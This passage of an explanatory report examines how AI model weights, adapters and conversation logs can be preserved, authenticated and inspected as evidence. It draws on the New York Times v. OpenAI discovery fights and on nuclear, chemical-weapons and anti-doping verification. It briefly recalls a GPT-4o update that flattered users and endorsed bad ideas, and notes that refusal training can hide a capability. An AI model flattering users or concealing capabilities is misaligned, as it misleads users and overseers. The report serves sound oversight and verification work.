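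The parties later agreed to narrow the order, and the court approved the change on 9 October 2025. According to Maatman and colleagues, OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve new logs ended as of 26 September, except for some listed accounts. It still had to keep the logs it had already segregated, apart from those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

The May order doesn't mention weights or model versions, and no order in the litigation is known to cover them. OpenAI's general duty to preserve relevant evidence may still cover them, since the publishers say the company copied their work to train its models. Without the weights, logs can show only what ChatGPT produced, and they may not clearly identify the model that produced it. According to a July 2026 motion by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI told them it had no documentation explaining every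 field in its conversation logs.

### The 20 million conversations

The publishers first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI had kept, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern a pretext.

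Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and Stein affirmed that decision on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting use of the data protected users well enough. Conversations that didn't reproduce articles were still relevant because they might support OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein also held that OpenAI had cited no authority requiring the least burdensome method.

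National Law Review adds that when one side controls the search tool, the index and the matching rule, the other side may be unable to check whether the results are complete. If the hypothetical firm offered to run the regulator's probe itself and send back the scores, the regulator could object for the same reason.

In September 2025, however, the same court refused to make the *Times* hand over prompts and outputs from its internal AI tool, finding them irrelevant to the main issues and too costly to review, according to Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, all from before the company introduced a filter to block reproduction of protected text. Such a filter can change what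 users receive without changing the weights, so a preservation request should also cover the filter's version and launch date.

### Privacy, secrecy and security

The privacy objection is strong for logs, which can contain medical questions, confessions and other people's names. Keeping them for years also exposes them to thieves and to unrelated legal demands. EU law makes an exception to the right to erasure when a legal claim requires the data, but a company can't easily invoke it for every conversation in case somebody sues.

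A firm could delete the text of a conversation and keep only a hash of the text combined with a long random number that the user also receives. The random number prevents anyone from guessing a short message and checking the guess against the hash. A user who had saved the transcript and the number could later prove that the conversation took place as recorded. The method wouldn't help the regulator find conversations that no user had saved.

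Privacy is a weaker reason to delete weights. A model can memorise some personal text from its training data, but weights don't contain a record of each user's conversations. Storing them also costs little. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at 16 bits, which costs about $40 a month at a typical cloud storage price of two cents per gigabyte a month. The 4-bit copy adds $10.

Trade secrecy isn't much of an objection to preservation either, because a firm discloses nothing by keeping its own files. It becomes a serious objection when someone asks to see them. Security matters from the start, because each extra copy is another target for thieves and an old model could still help with an attack. A firm can reduce the risk of theft by keeping one encrypted copy offline and splitting the key between two people. The balance therefore favours keeping the served weights, adapters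 and settings of every release for years, and keeping full logs for much less time unless a dispute is likely.

### Sanctions for lost evidence

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets out what a court may do when a party loses electronic information. The rule applies only if the party should have preserved the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as stopping the party from relying on what survives.

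A court can impose the harshest penalties only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, not merely that the party was careless. The court may then presume that the lost material was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the party.

If the hypothetical firm deleted its 4-bit copy but rebuilt it and matched the March hashes, Rule 37(e) wouldn't apply, because the firm would have replaced what it lost. But nobody can rebuild a lost adapter from the 16-bit file, so the regulator would have to show that the firm deleted it after the duty to preserve began. If the regulator wanted the court to presume that the adapter was unfavorable to the firm, it would also have to show that the firm deleted it to hide the evidence.

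Rule 37(b) applies when a party disobeys a court order, and it doesn't require that intent. It lets a court treat disputed facts as established or exclude evidence. A specific preservation order therefore helps the side that wants the evidence, even when the other side already has a general duty to preserve it.

The publishers rely on both provisions in their July 2026 motion. According to News Plaintiffs:

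- OpenAI had compressed tens of billions of ChatGPT logs since the lawsuit began, which made them unsearchable, and destroyed nearly all its API logs.
- It kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order, and had to replace over a million conversations in the 20 million sample as a result.
- It replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error".
- It first produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang called "unusable", and supplied a more readable version a week before the end of fact-finding.
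- It said for two years that it couldn't search its data for the publishers' work, although it had searched some of it and had held 78 million conversations without identifying details since June 2023.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, substantial copying of their work. They also want the court to give the jury a matching instruction and to award them their costs.

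OpenAI denies the accusations, which its spokesperson called "blatantly false" on the day of the filing, according to the Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In August it told the court that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports. It described its production of evidence as one of the largest in American litigation. Mealey’s *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI considers the disputed conduct routine in heavily contested cases. No ruling on the motion is known.

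The motion is hard to judge from outside because much of the testimony it relies on is redacted. The claim about the sample looks stronger than the claim about compression. Compressed logs still exist, so OpenAI can argue it hasn't lost them. The publishers say the conversations deleted from the sample are gone for good, and at least some of them disappeared while an explicit order was in force. Deletions before 13 May 2025 couldn't have breached that order, so the publishers need Rule 37(e) or another ground for those.

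Intent may be hard to prove even if the court accepts the publishers' account, because the best evidence may be in messages to lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to disclose such messages about its deletion of data from LibGen, a pirate library. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* reports that a February 2026 ruling protected OpenAI's communications with its lawyers.

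### Getting access to evidence the developer controls

Preserved weights are of no use to a claimant who can't get them examined. Cen and colleagues describe a trap they call the "privatization of proof", in which a court won't order access without supporting facts, and the claimant can't find those facts without access. It can involve models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure, all of which developers usually have more of than claimants. The New Jersey ruling that gave a defendant access to TrueAllele's source code was unusual. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over that code.

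Their proposed remedy is a three-step test. The court first decides whether the claimant is unable to prove the claim now but could prove it with the developer's level of access. If not, the test ends.

The second step compares the requested access with a baseline, which is the least access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The request passes if

benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access / risk of baseline access

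The benefit is roughly what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is the developer's possible loss, adjusted for its likelihood.

In the third step, the developer can propose an alternative, such as a supervised inspection. The alternative must be just as useful for proving the point and have at least as good a ratio. A developer that can't tolerate any disclosure may instead accept that the court will draw an unfavourable inference.

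The choice of baseline can decide whether a request passes. Suppose the regulator wants to examine the March model's internals, with a benefit of 100 and a risk of 5, for a ratio of 20. The request fails if the baseline is sending questions to the current chatbot, which has a benefit of 40 and a risk of 1, for a ratio of 40. But the current chatbot can't reproduce a breach that depended on the March adapter. If the baseline is instead running the March weights under supervision, with a benefit of 40 and a risk of 4, the baseline's ratio is 10 and the request passes. The model's identity therefore matters even before anyone has access to it.

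These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on. Cen and colleagues expect that a request for full weights would probably fail in their example, a copyright claim against a developer. They also discuss a developer that has retired its older models and says running them would cost too much. The developer could offer a search of the training data instead, but that wouldn't help the regulator, who needs to know how a particular model behaved.

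### Examining weights on the owner's premises

Two documents describe how investigators should handle digital evidence. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, covers identifying, collecting, copying and preserving it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's SP 800-86, from 2006, divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Both predate today's language models, but investigators could adapt the steps to a weight file that is too valuable to leave the firm's building:

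1. **Identify.** The investigators trace the product through the deployment records to a list of weight files, adapters, tokenizers, templates and serving software. They also find any script that might delete them, and the firm turns it off.
2. **Acquire.** ISO/IEC 27037 distinguishes taking a device from copying its data. Here the investigators copy the files to new drives, using read-only access. If the March model is still running, they copy it from the serving machine as well as the archive.
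3. **Hash.** Each side hashes the source and the copy on its own computer, since a rigged program could print whatever value its owner wanted.
4. **Seal.** The drives go into numbered tamper-evident bags, in a safe on the premises that needs a key from each side.
5. **Copy.** The analyst makes a working copy from the sealed one and checks its hash. The sealed copy goes back in the safe.
6. **Analyse.** The analyst works on an isolated machine in a locked room, with hashed tools and a record of every command. A neutral reviewer checks that results leaving the room don't contain weights.
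7. **Report.** The report lists the hashes, settings and software, along with anything that went wrong.

Under ISO/IEC 27037, the custody record should give each item a unique identifier and state who had access to it, when, where and why. It should also describe any unavoidable change, the reason for it and who was responsible. That would include loading a model in a different number format. The standard allows partial copying when a system is too large to copy in full or too important to switch off, provided investigators explain their choice.

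Courts have already accepted similar arrangements for source code. The New York court let the *Times* inspect ChatGPT's code only in a secure room disconnected from the internet, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). Corporate Counsel's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025) explains that lawyers have adapted these arrangements to training data, which is far larger.

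The News Plaintiffs say that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in their first week in OpenAI's inspection room in San Francisco, and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and stopped searches that were running. In November 2024, they lost their search results on one machine, a loss they blame on OpenAI's engineers.

OpenAI replies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the *Times* had asked for a change to the machine's set-up, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the *Times* was wrongly storing its searches. OpenAI says no data was lost and the *Times* only had to run the searches again. An agreed record of who requested each change, and a second copy of the results outside OpenAI's control, could have prevented most of this argument. An analyst computing activations on a firm's machines should insist on both.

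### Authenticating a model under US rules

Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what that party claims. The difficulty depends on the claim. The hypothetical firm can easily show that a drive holds the file it handed over in June, but to offer that file as the weights it served in March, it needs evidence of which weights it was serving then.

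The rule gives examples of acceptable evidence, and three of them suit AI models. An engineer who deployed the March release could testify to what it contained. A hash can serve as a distinctive characteristic of the file. The firm could also describe its logging system and show that it produces accurate results.

Since December 2017, two further rules have let a party authenticate electronic evidence with a written certificate instead of a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces accurate results, such as a log of the weight hash each server loaded. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification, usually a hash comparison, confirmed the copy. The party must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

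A certificate under Rule 902(14) would connect the examined copy to the reference copy. To connect the reference copy to the March service, the firm would also need testimony from the engineer or a certificate for its deployment logs. The regulator may have an easier task, because American courts often treat a party's own production of a document as evidence that it is genuine. If the regulator offers the firm's file against the firm, the firm can't easily say that it handed over a fake. The firm can't rely on its own production in this way when it offers the file in its own defence.

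### Gaps in custody

In American trials, gaps in the custody record normally affect how much weight the evidence deserves, not whether the jury may see it, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). Anti-doping tribunals, by contrast, can shift the burden of proof after certain departures from procedure. Courts ask for a fuller custody history when an item is easy to alter or hard to tell apart from others, such as a bag of white powder. In *United States v. Cardenas* (1989), a federal appeals court required enough evidence to make a swap or tampering improbable.

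Like the powder, a weight file that nobody has hashed could be altered or swapped without visible signs. Suppose the regulator's drive spent two weeks in an unlocked office. If both sides recorded the hash at handover and the file still matches it, the gap in custody hardly matters. Without a recorded hash, the regulator could offer testimony that few people knew about the drive and that the model still gives the same answers. A judge would probably admit the analysis, and the firm could tell the jury about the two weeks.

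A judge is more likely to exclude the file if the missing link is between the file and the events at issue. Suppose the firm's only evidence that the file contains the March weights is that it was in a folder called "March", and its engineers admit that they often put other checkpoints there. A judge could decide that no reasonable jury would find that these were the March weights. Even if the firm offered the file only as something it had found on its servers, the judge could exclude the expert's conclusions because they didn't fit the question in dispute.

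### The Chinese approach to registered data

Since 2018, rules from China's Supreme People's Court have allowed the country's internet courts to accept electronic data whose authenticity a party proves through electronic signatures, trusted timestamps, hash checks or records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter.

Rules on online litigation that took effect in August 2021 go further. If a technical check shows that data a party stored on a blockchain still matches, the court may find that nobody has altered it since it was stored, unless there is enough evidence to the contrary. If the other side gives reasons to think the data was false before it was stored, the court has to examine where it came from. If a party challenges the storage itself, the court can consider whether the platform's operator had ties to the party that used it.

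An American party usually has to explain through a witness or a certificate why a hash is reliable, while the Chinese rules specify what a matching hash establishes. Under either system, the hypothetical firm would have to prove that it had served the registered file in March.

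## Sealed, split and random samples in arms control and anti-doping

A judge can order the hypothetical firm to hand over evidence and penalise it for refusing. International inspectors seldom have that power, and their hosts may want them to find nothing. Three organisations have developed detailed procedures for these conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and investigates alleged attacks. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules for drug testing in sport. Some of their procedures would work for AI models, but others depend on physical properties that weights don't have.

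### Seals, cameras and swipe samples

An IAEA inspector may measure the uranium in a store and not return for months. In the meantime, the agency relies on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken basis for believing that the uranium is still there and unchanged. The IAEA safeguards glossary describes two ways to maintain it: containment, which relies on walls, containers and equipment that nobody can open or move unnoticed, and surveillance, which relies on inspectors or recording devices such as cameras.

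A seal joins the movable parts of a container, so that nobody can get in without opening the seal or breaking the container. Passive seals can be used only once and carry a unique number and unique markings. Active seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of cable and logs every opening and closing. Inspectors also have to check the container and the way the seal is attached, because someone could cut a hole in the container and leave the seal intact.

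Seals spare inspectors from measuring everything again, and they can "freeze" material that nobody has measured yet. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, the IAEA measures the material rather than concluding that some is missing. Where measuring would be difficult, it normally uses two containment or surveillance measures together.

A seal on the regulator's drive would help protect the link between the reference copy and the examined copy, but a hash does this more reliably and takes minutes to recheck. Seals and cameras in the firm's server room would do much less to protect the link between the March conversations and the deployed model, because staff can replace weights over the network.

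Inspectors also look for traces of past activity by wiping surfaces with very clean cloth. Particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across can reveal what a plant has handled. Two people normally take each sample, and only one of them touches the cloth. Before entering the site, they wipe their own hands and clothes so a laboratory can check whether they brought contamination with them.

The IAEA removes the country and place from the labels before sending swipe samples to laboratories in its member states, which makes it hard for a laboratory to slant the result. It also sends quality-control samples without identifying them as such.

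A neutral custodian could code models in the same way, giving an analyst several files labelled only with letters. This would protect the link between the examined copy and the reported activations from a biased analyst. It would work only if the models were closely related, because the analyst could otherwise tell them apart by their architecture or by asking each model who made it.

Swipe sampling has only a weak counterpart in AI disputes. A server may keep logs or temporary files from March, but someone could run an adapter and delete it without leaving a trace. Swiping the inspectors' own hands has a closer counterpart. Before the reference copy arrives, the analyst can run a known model through the laboratory's software and check that the activations are as expected.

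### Lost continuity in Iran

Under Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers, the IAEA monitored the country's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran gradually stopped carrying out its commitments, and in June 2022 it removed the surveillance and monitoring equipment the IAEA had used under the agreement. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and will not be able to restore it.

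Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined the attacks. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency then also lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium. It estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. The estimate is based on Iran's declarations, earlier inspections and how the plants had operated in the past.

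In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended that agreement in November. Iran wrote in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The IAEA accepts that the situation is unprecedented, but says Iran can't suspend its obligations under any circumstances.

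The dispute remains unresolved. By June 2026, the only declared site that inspectors had been able to visit recently was the Bushehr power plant. By mid-November, they still hadn't returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The day before the attacks began, the IAEA's governing board had found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to cooperate on undeclared material. For the declared uranium, the IAEA has told Iran that it can't rule out diversion without reports and access, which is a weaker finding than that diversion occurred.

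If inspectors return, they can measure whatever uranium they find and compare it with the estimate, but they can't measure years of unobserved centrifuge production. The hypothetical firm's archived file is like the uranium, because anyone with access can hash it again. What the firm's servers were running in March is more like the centrifuge production, because a gap in the logs may be permanent. In that case, the regulator could report that it can't verify the firm's account, without claiming that the account is false.

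### Split samples and blind controls

Chemical inspectors choose what to inspect, but the site's own staff normally take the sample while the inspectors watch. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets the inspected country keep part of every sample or take a duplicate. The country's representatives may also watch any on-site analysis and check the inspectors' equipment on arrival. If samples leave the site, at least two laboratories designated by the OPCW must analyse them. The inspectors give the country a signed list of everything they are taking away, and a representative countersigns to acknowledge it.

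The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* describes how inspectors split a sample into eight portions. One goes to the inspected country for reference, two are for on-site analysis, and five are for outside laboratories if needed.

The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes how the organisation tested its arrangements for outside analysis early that year. A laboratory in Singapore prepared a liquid to stand in for evidence. The exercise leader split, sealed and sent it to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands, where staff checked the seals and the weight of each vial.

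The OPCW's chemists had meanwhile made control and blank vials that looked the same as the evidence. The controls contained a known amount of a chemical covered by the treaty, and the blanks contained none. Laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States each received one vial of each kind. All three identified the chemical in the control, reported nothing in the blank, and found the same treaty chemical in the evidence. One laboratory also found a second chemical in the evidence after greatly concentrating the sample.

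If a laboratory had reported a chemical in its blank, the OPCW would have suspected contamination or a mistake. If the laboratory had missed the chemical in the control, a negative result on the evidence sample would have meant little. The second chemical shows why laboratories also need to agree in advance on the faintest trace they should report.

Bad weather held up the British shipment overnight, and a missing airport clearance delayed the American one by three days. A custody record has to cover unplanned stops like these, since they may give someone a chance to interfere. The exercise also exposed weaknesses in physical security at the OPCW's laboratory.

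Controls would be especially useful for testing the hypothetical firm's claim that its model shows no sign of the forbidden capability. A custodian could give the expert three coded models: the March model, a close relative known to have the capability, and one known to lack it. If the expert's probe missed the capability in the relative known to have it, a negative result on the March model would be worthless. Like the second laboratory, the controls protect the link between the examined copy and the reported finding. Making them would be harder than adding a chemical to a vial, because someone would have to train a dangerous model and keep it secure. For some capabilities that may be too risky, and a harmless substitute would test the probe less well.

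Two laboratories are also less independent than they seem if both analyse the model with the same faulty software. The laboratories need to agree on at least one set of settings, because Mahale's circuit experiments showed that different settings can give different findings on identical weights.

According to the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016), the original chemicals in stored samples can break down within weeks or last for years. The breakdown products can still identify a weapon. After the attack on Ghouta, Syria, in August 2013, investigators found both sarin and its breakdown products in the soil. An intact weight file, by contrast, will give the same evidence in ten years, but a deleted adapter leaves no comparable traces from which an investigator could identify it.

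### A and B samples and the burden of proof

In a standard urine test, an official watches the athlete provide the sample. The athlete chooses a kit, divides the urine between bottles A and B, and seals both. The laboratory sees a code number instead of a name. If it finds a banned substance in the A sample, the athlete can ask for the B sample to be analysed, and can attend the opening and analysis or send a representative. If the B sample doesn't confirm the finding, the case based on that finding normally fails.

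An athlete who attends the opening can check the sample's number and seal before the seal is broken. In the regulator's case, representatives of both sides could check the drive's number and seal, then each compute the hash. This would let them confirm that the examined copy matches the reference copy. A second analysis might also expose a mistake in the first, but not one that both analyses shared.

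Article 3 of WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) covers proof of doping. The new Code takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *The 2027 Code Companion for Athletes* (2026). New Zealand's version of the rules, the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3*, shows how the burden of proof can move:

1. The rules presume that an accredited laboratory followed the international standard for laboratories.
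2. The athlete can rebut this by proving that the laboratory departed from the standard in a way that could reasonably have caused the positive result.
3. The commission then has to prove that the departure did not cause it.

Departures from other standards don't invalidate a result by themselves. But the Code in force until the end of 2026 also lets the burden of proof shift for certain mistakes in collecting or handling samples, and for failing to give the athlete proper notice of the opening of the B sample.

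A baseball case outside WADA's system shows the effect of a stricter approach to procedure. In February 2012 an arbitrator overturned Ryan Braun's 50-game suspension because the collector had kept Braun's sealed sample at home over a weekend instead of shipping it promptly. Braun later admitted using banned products in 2011. Under WADA's approach, the dispute would have been about whether the delay could reasonably have caused the positive result.

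WADA's approach suits AI models because it separates harmless lapses from serious ones. A missing signature on the custody form can't have changed the finding if the drive's hash still matches. If the firm's expert paired the weights with the wrong tokenizer, that could reasonably explain why the probe found nothing, so the firm should have to show that the error wasn't the cause. With the file intact, the firm could rerun the analysis with the right tokenizer.

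The presumption in favour of the laboratory is harder to transfer to interpretability. WADA accredits its laboratories, and laboratories must pass several stages of proficiency testing before they can work for the OPCW, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. Interpretability has no comparable scheme, so whoever offers the analysis should have to prove from the start that it followed the agreed procedure.

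### How many items an inspector has to check

Inspectors can't measure every container in a large store, so they check a random sample. Suppose a store has *N* items, someone has altered *d* of them, and an inspector checks *n*. Any one altered item escapes if it is among the items that the inspector leaves alone, which has a probability of 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that all *d* escape is therefore about

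(1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*

The true chance is slightly lower. Once one altered item has taken a place among the unchecked items, fewer places remain for the others. If the inspector is willing to accept a probability *b* of missing them all, then

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*d* = *b*

1 − *n*/*N* = *b*^(1/*d*)

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

The IAEA uses this formula and rounds up. If ten of 1,000 items are altered and the inspector accepts a 5% chance of missing all ten, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.741 and *n* is 259. An exact calculation gives 258, so the approximation adds one check. If only one item is altered, the inspector has to check 950.

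| Altered items among 1,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 50 | 59 |
| 100 | 30 |

The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the circumstances. If ten of 1,000 items have been altered, reaching these probabilities requires 23, 67 and 206 checks, respectively.

To choose *d*, the IAEA works out how many items someone would have to empty to get a worrying amount of material. If that amount is 25 kg and each container holds 2.5 kg, *d* is ten. Someone might instead take a little from many containers. The inspector would then have more altered items to find, but each would be harder to recognise, so the IAEA divides its sample between quick checks and more precise measurements.

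The basic formula assumes that an inspector always recognises an altered item. If each check detects an alteration with probability *p*, an altered item goes undetected with probability 1 − *pn*/*N*, and the required number of checks becomes *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))/*p*. At a detection rate of 80%, the inspector in the example would need 324 checks.

### Hashing all the weights and sampling the requests

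Random sampling works for nuclear material because a bomb needs a minimum amount of it, but no such minimum applies to weights. Liu and Tsai changed a model's answers by altering one row of its token table. In their example of a seven-billion-weight model with about 27 million blocks, a row of 4,096 weights would fill about 16 blocks. A checker would need to sample about 4.6 million blocks to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those 16. At 800 bytes each, the proofs alone would take up about 3.7 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model at 4 bits.

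Hashing the whole file takes seconds on an ordinary computer and would reveal a change to a single weight. The regulator should therefore insist on hashing every file in full. Sampling blocks makes sense only if the firm won't let anyone read the whole file.

Logged requests are different because replaying each one takes time and exposes another user's conversation. Suppose the firm logged a million requests in March and secretly sent 1% of them to another model. A random sample of 300 would give the regulator a 95% chance of including at least one diverted request. If the firm diverted only 0.1%, the regulator would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. These sample sizes assume that replaying a diverted request always reveals the substitution. This may be harder with short answers, so they may require more checks.

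A clean sample would be evidence that the firm generally used the registered model in March, but not that it did so in any particular conversation. If one request in a million had been substituted, the regulator would have to check 950,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. The regulator should therefore replay every disputed conversation and use the random sample to test the rest of the service.

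Sampling also suits servers. If a firm had 200 servers and ten were running a different model, checking 52 at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. But a firm that knew which servers the inspector had chosen could load the approved weights onto them before the check.

The IAEA faces a similar problem at nuclear fuel factories. Operators submit their operating data in near real time, in what the agency calls mailbox declarations, and inspectors check it on random dates at short notice. The firm could likewise send the regulator an hourly list of the weight hash on every server. The regulator would pick servers to inspect only after receiving the list.

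A short-notice check could give only seconds of warning, because staff can often load new weights in minutes. Attestation with a fresh nonce could be that fast, unlike an inspector's visit. The IAEA also inspects some plants simultaneously, in case they lend each other material and inspectors count it twice. A dishonest firm wouldn't need to borrow, because it could copy the approved file to every server the regulator picked. The regulator should therefore challenge all the selected servers at once.

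The same property rules out the accounting central to nuclear inspections. Inspectors compare the uranium a plant should have with the uranium it has, and investigate any difference that measurement error can't explain. Copying a model removes nothing from the original, so an inventory of the firm's files can't reveal an extra copy running elsewhere.

### Perfect copies, false originals and leaks

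An A and a B sample are two parts of one physical specimen, whereas two copies of a weight file are identical, so a second copy gives no independent evidence of what the firm served in March. It does guard against later tampering, because if someone alters the examined copy, the other side can produce its own and show the difference. A recorded hash would also reveal the change, but it can't replace a damaged file.

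Neither a hash nor a second copy protects against a false original, such as a harmless model that the hypothetical firm retrained in May. An athlete could similarly substitute someone else's urine, so an official watches the athlete provide the sample. Sealing and splitting protect the firm's file only after the firm hands it over, so a person or a monitoring system had to be observing the firm in March.

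Weights can also leak. A country reveals few secrets by giving an inspector a vial of its chemicals, though some companies limit the analysis to protect trade secrets. But a weight file is the firm's product, and anyone who copies it can run it, sell it or remove its safeguards. Sending five copies to outside laboratories would multiply that risk. Two teams could instead take turns examining one copy in the same locked room.

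If the seal on a uranium container breaks, the IAEA can measure the contents to settle whether anything is missing. A matching hash proves that the evidence on a drive with a broken seal is unaltered, but somebody may still have copied it. Encryption protects against copying better than a seal does.

### A step-by-step procedure for the hypothetical case

The following procedure combines the three systems with the technical checks available for AI models. It adds a neutral custodian, blind controls and a second analysis to the steps adapted from ISO/IEC 27037 for examining weights on the firm's premises. No court, regulator or treaty body is known to have adopted it.

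1. **Agree on the rules.** The firm and the regulator appoint a neutral custodian. Before anyone opens a file, they write down the question, the analysis settings, the thresholds, and which mistakes in procedure will shift the burden of proof.
2. **Freeze the evidence.** The firm stops all automatic deletion, and the custodian seals the archive drives until copying starts.
3. **Take the reference copy.** The regulator chooses the machines, and the firm's engineers copy the files while the regulator's expert and the custodian watch. They copy every part of the deployed model, from the weights to the serving software. If anything is missing, they record what it was and what the firm offers instead.
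4. **Hash every file in full.** The firm, the regulator and the custodian each do this and sign the list before they leave, and the custodian has it timestamped.
5. **Test the original.** The expert compares the files with any manifests, deployment logs and outside tests from March, then replays every disputed conversation and a random sample of the others. Neither side chooses the sample alone. If the files don't match the March evidence, any later findings apply only to the files.
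6. **Seal the copies.** The custodian keeps one encrypted copy in a sealed bag and prepares another for analysis. The firm keeps a third. The custodian divides the key to the first two into three parts, one for each party, so that any two parts can unlock them. The firm can't block the examination by withholding its part, and a thief with one part can't read the weights.
7. **Prepare the controls.** The custodian gives code letters to the March model, a close relative known to have the forbidden capability, and another known to lack it. Only the custodian knows which is which.
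8. **Open the working copy together.** Both sides check the seal number and compute the hashes. If a hash differs, they stop, record it, and make a new copy from the sealed one.
9. **Examine it twice.** Two teams work separately on an isolated machine that logs every run. Each team gives its report to the custodian before seeing the other's.
10. **Reveal the codes.** If a team got the controls wrong, its finding about the March model counts for little. If the teams disagree, each repeats its analysis with the other's settings.
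11. **Settle objections.** A party that objects to a departure from the procedure has to show that it could reasonably have caused the finding. The other party then has to show that it didn't, if possible by repeating the analysis from the sealed copy.
12. **Close the record.** The custodian erases the working copy and keeps the sealed one until the last appeal is over.

As the case stands, the regulator would reach step 5 without the 4-bit weights or the adapter, and careful handling after that couldn't make up for their absence.

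## Which checkpoint the dispute is about

Custody procedures protect whichever files the parties put in the sealed bag. Before that, the parties have to settle on the relevant checkpoint, the one whose properties decide the legal question. The hypothetical firm might have six candidates:

- the 4-bit model with an adapter that produced the March conversations
- the 16-bit checkpoint that its safety team tested in February, before release
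- the model running in April, when the regulator first complained
- an internal version, never released, that the firm had not yet trained to refuse dangerous requests
- the base model, trained only to predict text, from which the firm made the others
- a copy that a business customer fine-tuned on its own documents

The right choice depends on the accusation.

### Harmful acts and forbidden capabilities

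If the accusation is that a model did something harmful, the natural version to examine is the one that did it, because only that version, with its adapter and instructions, caused the harm. The main argument against this choice is that the version may no longer exist or may be impossible to identify.

A claimant may prefer the version running at the time of the complaint, because both sides can watch someone copy it. But the firm may have changed the model since the incident, perhaps because of it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Someone who complained in May about a conversation on 26 April would have found a different model under the same name.

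The version running in April is the right one if the regulator wants an order to stop a continuing breach, but it is less useful for proving fault in March. In American federal courts, Rule of Evidence 407 generally stops a claimant from using a later fix to prove that the earlier product was defective. The claimant can still use the fix to show that a safer version was feasible, if the firm disputes that.

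When the accusation concerns a capability, which checkpoint matters depends mostly on the wording of the rule. A ban on offering the public a model with a certain capability covers every version the public could reach, even if nobody used the capability. A ban on developing the capability also covers internal versions. An internal version not yet trained to refuse may be the best place to look for the capability, because refusal training can hide a capability without removing it. The firm's best reply is that no user had access to that version, and that later training may have removed the capability as well as hiding it.

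The base model is useful to examine because it often stays available longer than the releases made from it. If an analyst finds detailed knowledge of network attacks in it, the later versions probably started with that knowledge. But tests on the base model can't show how readily the March chatbot shared that knowledge, and finding no such knowledge in the base model doesn't rule out that an adapter added it.

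### Defective designs and false safety claims

The law usually judges whether a design was defective as of a particular date. In American product law, that is generally the date when the seller sold or distributed the product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, if the manufacturer keeps control after the sale, a court judges the product as it was when that control ended. A firm that hosts a chatbot never gives up control, so it can be liable if an update introduces a defect or if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. A claimant would therefore usually want the version that caused the harm rather than the first release.

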